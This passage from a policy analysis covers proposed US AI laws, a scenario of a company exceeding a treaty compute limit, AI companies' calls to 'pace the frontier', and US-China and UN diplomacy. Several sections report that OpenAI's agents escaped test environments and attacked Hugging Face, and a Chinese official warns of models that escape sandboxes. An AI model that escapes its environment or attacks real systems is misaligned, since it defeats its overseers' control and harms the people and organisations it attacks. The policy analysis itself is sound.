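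Critics doubt that the bill would achieve even its own purpose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. That is a serious drawback in domestic regulation, but it matters less for a treaty, whose parties need a common minimum that each can check.

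The Obernolte–Trahan draft would supply auditors who could do the checking. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to hire outside auditors every six months. CAISI would license the auditors, who would have full access to company records, staff and systems. The Justice Department could seek up to $1 million a day for violations and ask a court to order compliance. CAISI would receive up to $100 million a year for three years, if Congress provided the money.

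But unlike treaty inspectors, auditors under the draft would judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. They could approve a very large model on those grounds even if a treaty prohibited training it.

Another clause would forbid any government to use information that a company had given CAISI "to regulate an activity of such entity". This seems at odds with CAISI's duty to refer audit findings to the Justice Department, and a company facing a treaty inspection would have good reason to invoke the clause in court. The draft also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activities, so China would learn little from it about American military AI.

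Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. As Saxena describes it, the FRONTIER Act bases a company's duties on what its system can do. A regulator would therefore need a separate rule to apply a cap measured in training operations.

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Because the bill restricts release, a company could still train a larger model and keep it for its own use.

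| Bill | Last reported stage | Dealings with other governments | What an agreement could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | House Homeland Security Committee | None reported | Shutdown orders and inspections of commercial systems |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House Energy and Commerce Committee | None reported | Outside audits and incident reports |
| Great American AI Act draft | Split into 11 bills; those in the Science Committee approved there | Standards coalitions, with limits on China | Licensed auditors and a larger CAISI |
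| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Standards coalitions, with limits on China | Common test methods |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced in the Senate | Mainly a domestic testing scheme | Compulsory testing before release |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | Sent to the Senate Banking Committee | Chip sales only | Records of chip exports |

Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter laws but had not yet published its text. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that stopped states from going further, and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session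 ends on 3 January.

### A company that trains above a treaty limit

Suppose the Senate approved a treaty under which the United States and China each promised to prevent any training run above 10^26 operations. An American company then starts a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips in Texas. Under the earlier assumptions, the run would take about 289 days and cost about $1.4 billion.

The government might not know about the run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the Commerce Department about runs above 10^26, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the President to demand information from companies and inspect their premises for national defence. Trump could revive the requirement while that law is in force, but most of the law expires whenever Congress fails to renew it, which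 makes it a weak basis for a long treaty. The maximum penalty for refusing to cooperate is $10,000 and a year in prison. California would probably learn little until the company released the model or had an accident.

The Commerce Department licenses exports and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, but no federal agency has the authority to require a license for training an AI model. The Sanders–Casar bill would give that authority to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

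CAISI could visit a private data center if the company invited it. The Federal Trade Commission could demand documents, but it mainly deals with competition, fraud and unfair treatment of consumers. Chinese or international inspectors would have no right to enter the data center. Congress solved this problem for chemical plants in the 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law lets the government get a warrant when an owner refuses to admit inspectors. Commerce Department staff accompany the international teams, so the department already has some experience with such inspections.

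Prosecutors also could not charge the company's executives with exceeding the limit, because no statute makes it a crime. If the company had publicly promised to respect the limit, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deceiving the public. If the company had put the limit in the safety plan it published under California law, the state could sue it for breaking the plan. The maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.07 percent of the cost of the run. The federal government could also stop buying the company's products.

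Trump might try to stretch an older law, the Defense Production Act, to cover computing power. The Act lets a President direct scarce materials and facilities towards national defence. The company would argue that Congress has never authorised a limit on AI training. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of such economic and political importance. The company would have a good chance of winning, and if a judge let it continue training during the lawsuit, it might finish before the case ended.

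To carry out the treaty, Congress would have to prohibit training runs above the limit, define how to count operations, and require companies to give notice before starting a run. It would also have to choose and fund an agency, provide for foreign inspectors, and protect trade secrets.

The penalties would have to be much larger than California's. If Congress adopted the $1 million daily penalty in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Texas company would owe about $289 million by the end of the run, a fifth of what it had spent on computing. A company that expected the model to earn billions might pay that rather than comply. At the $20 million a day that the AI Kill Switch Act would charge for defying an emergency order, the Texas company would owe $5.8 billion. Prison terms or a court order to stop would be more reliable than either penalty.

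The timing of these laws would also matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began in May 2000. During a similar three-year delay, the Texas company could finish its run three times.

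## What AI companies, their employees and their trade groups say

Since July the heads of several leading AI companies have said they want to slow down. They have mostly talked about pacing, which means improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, rather than a treaty. A company can do some of that alone, but national regulation would bind every developer in the United States, and a binding international agreement would restrain Chinese developers too. OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have asked for national laws, and Amodei has also proposed some narrow international agreements. No head of a leading company appears to have endorsed a treaty that would pause AI development worldwide.

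### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day, and the blogger Simon Willison soon put the total at 1,324. The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

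The signatories argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field together. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their request that the US government support "an international effort" to develop those means. Their main concern is AI systems that do AI research, a narrower target than that of the Sanders–Casar pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the letter but pointed out that it asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without asking anyone to slow down yet.

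Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. OpenAI had also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. After seeing this, employees may have been reluctant to suggest specific new powers for the government.

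An international effort to develop tools could just mean joint research on verification. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to write common guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. The Liccardo–Kiley bill would pay for similar work, and negotiators would need the results before making binding commitments.

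### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weaker ones of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

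His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law may stand in their way, so they would need help from the government.
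3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while dealing with the difficulty of verification.

Amodei is not asking companies to stop training models. His third step is not a call for a treaty either, because governments can coordinate through a joint statement or a hotline. But according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, he goes further later in his essay and describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). SALT I was binding, so an agreement modelled on it presumably would be too.

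The opinion piece argues that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but nobody outside a company can measure how fast its AI is improving itself. It also claims that a data center training a model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. That may be too strong, since researchers have detected training from simulated power readings. However, power readings would not show how much of a company's research was done by AI.

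Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips throughout. The same piece cites a game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which studies a leading country that pauses while its rival races to catch up. In that model, the rival stops racing if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, showing Chinese officials what went wrong in American tests might do more for an agreement than tighter controls. According to the piece, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

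This fits his company's earlier thinking. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 says safety talks with China will have the best chance once the United States has secured its advantage in chips. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a plan that The Decoder read as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies. The Toda Peace Institute objected that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten countries outside the alliance as much as those inside it. The third step of the September plan partly addresses that objection.

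In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first would disappear if China paused too, so thezvi asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei doesn't seem to have answered, though he put a full pause on his ladder in September.

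The November essay is clearer about American law. Amodei proposes to require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators placed inside companies. He also wants limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the overall pace of progress. He would let states pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules could still face lawsuits for harm caused by its carelessness.

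### How other companies replied

Some people at OpenAI had reached similar views before Amodei published his first essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Pachocki as doubting that any company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported.

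Sam Altman agreed with Amodei three days later that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

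According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If each company can decide for itself when to delay a model, there is less need for an agreement between companies, let alone between governments.

| Who | Pacing | National regulation | International agreement |
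|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes, but opposes a pause | Wants audits, evaluators and speed limits in law | Narrow agreements first; talks with China while keeping export controls |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI wants mandatory national rules | Wants governments to cooperate |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported Amodei's proposal | None reported in his reply | Has said he would support a pause if others paused |
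| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed with Amodei | Backed a California safety bill in 2024 | None reported in his reply |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that a joint slowdown is unnecessary | Meta objected to the same California bill | None reported |
| Signatories of the employees' letter | Want the means to slow down later | Not a subject of the letter | An international effort to develop the means |

### The speeches to the Security Council

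Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, a few hours after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Amodei made the more specific requests. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, he wanted countries to start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for loss of control and misuse, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for governments to verify one another's promises.

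The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members, including the United States and China, to develop biological weapons by any method, so a ban limited to governments' own weapons programmes would add little. Amodei would also forbid anyone to allow AI to be used to develop these weapons, which could oblige governments to make sure that commercial models refuse to help. That would be hard on companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards.

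Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Council a reason to be careful with such rules. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that his company used a Chinese model to respond to the July attack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. An agreement that required every model to refuse hacking requests might therefore have weakened Hugging Face's defences.

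Altman told the Council that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted governments to make the most important decisions, but press accounts of the speech mention no particular agreement. He had been more specific in a May 2023 post on OpenAI's website about governing superintelligence, written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the strongest systems and order audits. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year.

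### Positions on the two bills

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including two named in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. He called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future", and said he was not speaking for his employer.

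Their endorsements show that some people inside the companies would accept the bill, though probably far fewer than signed the July letter. The letter called for research and preparation, while the bill would stop the companies from training new leading models.

None of the leading developers appears to have publicly endorsed or opposed either the Sanders–Casar bill or the Liccardo–Kiley bill by early December. Amodei's objection to a pause would apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, although that bill's ban on "AI building AI" partly resembles the speed limits he wants.

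Anthropic and OpenAI have less obvious reasons to dislike the Liccardo–Kiley bill. It covers testing, incident reports and verification, all of which Amodei raised at the UN, and it would protect American companies from distillation. The companies may be waiting for a final text, or may see no reason to put effort into a bill with little chance of a vote.

According to thezvi, Amodei backs three narrower bills about China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten controls on chip sales, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to be able to verify where the chips are, which would also help the inspectors of any future agreement. So the China bills he has endorsed by name would mainly deny the country technology.

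### Chipmakers, trade groups and political money

Nvidia would have a lot to lose from an agreement that required chips to be registered or to have checks built in. In August 2025 it published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", arguing that hidden controls in chips would create security holes for hackers. Its objection applies most strongly to chips that an outside authority could switch off, which researchers have proposed as one way to enforce a limit on training. Nvidia has since worked on software that reports a chip's location, but a treaty could not rely on it because customers choose whether to install it.

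Trade groups have given more attention to state laws than to treaties. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, supported the failed 2025 proposal on state AI rules. Large technology companies help fund ITIF, the think tank that rejected the Sanders–Casar bill.

Political committees funded by the AI industry have also fought mainly over domestic rules. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour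 AI safeguards.

This spending complicates the companies' calls for national rules, because a national law can also override stricter state laws. Amodei says he wants a federal law to set a minimum, while Leading the Future wants it to replace the state laws.

Lobbying records cannot yet show much about the two bills. Firms report to Congress every quarter, and Sanders and Casar introduced the bills a week before the third quarter ended. Fourth-quarter reports are not due until 20 January 2027. Those may show that a company lobbied on S. 5493 but not which side it took, because lobbyists are asked to list bills but not to give their position. The reports also don't break down spending by bill.

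### Whether the calls cost the companies anything

Sanders's office said in September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their words, according to MeriTalk. A company that asks for a global agreement loses nothing while none exists, and it can blame governments for the delay. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council not to accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", and said the race was a product of their own choices.

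Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the rate of progress would benefit the leading company, because it would keep its lead if every developer could improve its models by only a fixed amount each year. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want.

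The companies' record on legislation gives this charge some support, though on state law it fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. *Time* reported that in 2023, while Altman was calling for global oversight, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown for very expensive models, and argued that such rules should be federal. Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the milder California law that took effect in 2026.

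Altman said at the UN that companies had slowed down alone before and would do so again. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the July attack, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. In August the company said it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, and by 25 September it had announced another pause, covering its most capable models.

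At the rental price used earlier, a two-week pause that left 100,000 chips idle would waste about $67 million, although OpenAI could use many of them to serve customers in the meantime. Despite these pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The pauses followed failures of its own security, so they are better evidence that OpenAI will stop after an accident than that it would stop to let a rival's safety work catch up.

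Anthropic's evaluators had started work by November, a step the White House Accord of 29 September also encouraged. But thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Treaty inspectors, some of them Chinese, would meet the same resistance. If companies won't show everything to evaluators they chose, their general support for verification is weak evidence of what they would let a foreign inspector see.

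Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a point on which he and Karpf agree. He adds that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead on principle. His main reason for limiting how far American companies slow down is that China might overtake them. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

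That lead may leave more room to slow down than the companies suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the compute used for the strongest models grows fourfold each year, it doubles every six months, so an American company that gave up half its compute would fall back about six months, nearly all of the six-to-seven-month lead. But Chinese companies would slow down too, as Casar argues.

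ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding finished models back for longer tests would probably reduce the lead only slightly. A breakthrough in China could prove these estimates wrong. If they are roughly right, companies that want to slow down could support a binding American law now, as Amodei does, without waiting for China to sign an agreement.

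## The positions of the Trump administration and other governments

Governments, which would have to make any international agreement on AI, face three separate questions: whether to talk to one another about the dangers, whether to rely on voluntary promises, and whether to accept binding rules. The United States and China have agreed to talk. At home, the Trump administration relies mostly on companies' promises, while China has begun to write binding safety rules for its developers. Neither government has published a text accepting a pause or a binding international limit on how powerful AI systems may become.

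### Trump at the United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* He compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in", though he had earlier said that the government would monitor it through the Justice Department if necessary.

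Taken literally, the speech would rule out almost any international agreement. But Trump was probably responding to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had called for more oversight less than an hour earlier, and to more than 20 leaders who had suggested a new UN institution the day before. Two days after the speech, he discussed AI with Xi Jinping. After their November meeting, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd (2026) reported in the Epoch Times.

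Trump therefore seems to object more to supervision by an international organisation than to terms he has personally agreed with Xi. This helps the senators who asked him to start with China, but makes Ansari's request for a global framework harder to meet.

In November, Trump also said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause would probably not meet this condition, because investors value AI companies partly for the stronger models they expect the companies to sell. Shared tests or a duty to report accidents would cost the companies far less.

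Trump has been inconsistent about what China wants. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, CBS News reported. If China does want that, it might be willing to discuss a limit, though perhaps only one that mainly restricted American companies.

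### The accord with six companies

The administration's main response to the summer's incidents is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

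Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could report a dangerous model to the board, but the board could release it anyway. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also rely on outside auditors, but the Justice Department could go to court if a company ignored its duties.

An accord of this kind gives American negotiators little to offer. A social media account linked to Chinese state media had already argued that Washington must first show that safety rules bind its own companies. Chinese officials could also point out that the administration uses compulsion when it chooses, as in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

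### Two accounts of the September summit

The White House published its account of the Washington summit as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times quoted its passage on AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published China's account as a list of eight outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both accounts record the dialogue and the incident channel, but neither defines an incident or contains a promise to limit anything.

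The US and China did not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use that term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", as Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reported.

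The name would matter in a binding agreement because governments that sign a treaty in two languages usually give both texts equal authority, and a term that only one side accepts can lead to disputes about what the treaty covers. A limit on "super intelligence" would apply to a spam filter if the treaty used Trump's meaning, but to no existing system if it used the Sanders–Casar meaning. Negotiators could avoid the problem by defining the covered systems directly, for example by training compute.

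Chinese officials also described more agreement on substance. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The passage in the American fact sheet contains only a promise to "exchange views". During the talks, Xi also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was probably complaining about American chip controls, among other things.

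According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel. If one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other's airspace, officers would need to explain it within minutes, and they would be more likely to call their military counterparts than to use a dialogue run by finance officials.

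Each government also set a date for the next AI exchange, but the Chinese list puts it "in" November and the American fact sheet "by" November. The exchange may have happened on time, since Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to a report of 11 November in which Bessent apparently announced that a new AI dialogue had begun, but this is weak evidence.

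### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent's television interview the next day is the main evidence that they reached an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that neither government had included it in any written statement after the talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about the agreement.

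By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, both governments recorded it in writing, so an American official could quote the Chinese text back to Beijing. The 2026 understanding may be much broader, but if China broke it, the United States would have only an American official's description to rely on.

The rule would also have very different effects under Bessent's two descriptions of it. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile and fires without waiting for an order, because a person would be too slow. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, the navy would have to stop using that mode. If the rule covers only a "major military operation", the gun would be allowed, as would many newer weapons.

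Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. An officer who has eight seconds to approve a target may be involved only as a formality. Liao says that China's armed forces want AI because it would let them act faster than their opponents. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of AI. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence chief, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

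Congress could strengthen the American side of the understanding with Xi Jinping by passing a law that would bind the US military even if Xi denied having agreed to anything. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat of Arizona, introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which aims to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but it has not passed.

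Bessent, one of the main American officials handling the talks, said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best American defence against them was for American companies to stay at the frontier. On this view, faster progress protects the United States, and a pause would remove that protection.

### The San Francisco Declaration

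The administration has gone further with its allies than with China, but on a different subject. Tseng reports in The Epoch Times that on 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, a State Department programme started in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy.

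The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure, including ports and energy systems. They defined sensitive technologies partly by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" could gain by stealing or acquiring them. They also agreed to help enforce one another's rules and to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, one of them on AI security and resilience. Tseng describes no limit on what the signatories' own companies may build.

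The declaration appears to be a political commitment, but the cooperation it promises could help an agreement that does limit AI. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory in AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore host large data centers. If these governments try to stop smuggling by sharing records of who buys chips, they could later use the same records to find an undeclared cluster. But China would be unlikely to trust records kept by a group that excludes it.

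At almost the same time (15 November according to Tseng, 16 November according to The Straits Times), the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Four days after the declaration, Trump was in Shenzhen discussing guardrails with Xi. Bessent said afterwards that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they may buy with a licence. If that is right, an American offer of more H200s in return for inspections would have little appeal to China. Chinese companies might still want the stronger chips that Washington will not let them buy.

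### Beijing on slowing down

China's foreign ministry replied to the declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objecting to "exclusive groupings", Tseng reports. China has consistently taken this position. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, and in September the commerce ministry accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power", Common Dreams reported.

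When Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke in favour of pacing, China Daily, a state newspaper, called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody's interests. These responses came before the summit, after Amodei had proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first. China Daily also objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". An American negotiator could use that objection, but the newspaper did not say what China would accept if it were included.

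In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. He said it would coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology. As he described it, the organization would be more like a development agency than a nuclear inspectorate. A government that wanted China to accept limits on AI could try to add them to this organization, since China already supports it, but Chinese officials would probably ask for easier access to chips and models in return.

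### China's rules against loss of control

Chinese regulators also take some of these dangers seriously in domestic policy. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China's AI safety framework recognises that advanced systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and calls for users to know what an agent has decided on its own and to keep the final say.

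On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Chinese regulator, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done almost exactly that in July. China is also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said would be the world's first.

These rules could give American and Chinese experts a common subject. If the Chinese standard required a test of whether an agent tries to leave its environment, CAISI could run the same test on American models and the two sides could compare results. But the standard would govern how agents behave and would not stop a developer from training a larger model, so it is not evidence that China would accept a cap on compute.

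China relies on security assessments and outside tests, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Many of its developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so a promise to shut down a dangerous model would be harder for China to keep than for a company like Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls.

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says much the same about Chinese models. Each government could therefore want the other to restrain its hacking tools, and a narrow agreement not to let those tools attack hospitals or power grids might suit both. But the intelligence services of both countries would want exemptions.

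### The call by 22 leaders

In 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the strongest joint statement by governments that year. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders had endorsed it on 21 September, including European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

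They wanted developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to look into creating a body that would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI passed certain capability thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, describes the leaders as urging binding measures. The statement is not binding and doesn't set the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which together host nearly all the leading developers, had not signed when it was launched. Still, some signatories control things an agreement would need. The Netherlands, for example, could control sales of ASML's chipmaking machines. Australia, Singapore and the United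 Arab Emirates signed both this call and the San Francisco Declaration, so they apparently see no conflict between protecting technology from rivals and asking for an institution that would include those rivals.

The UN has few ways to turn such a call into law. The General Assembly can recommend rules but cannot impose them on its members. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Guterres welcomed the call and urged the United States and China to talk as Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War, Gulf News reported.

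The UN's scientific panel on AI is a source of evidence that belongs to neither the United States nor China. On 21 September it published a brief about the attack on Hugging Face and the risk of losing human control. Borenstein says the brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. If Chinese officials distrust what American companies say about their own accidents, they might give more weight to a panel of scientists from many countries.

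### Binding rules in Europe

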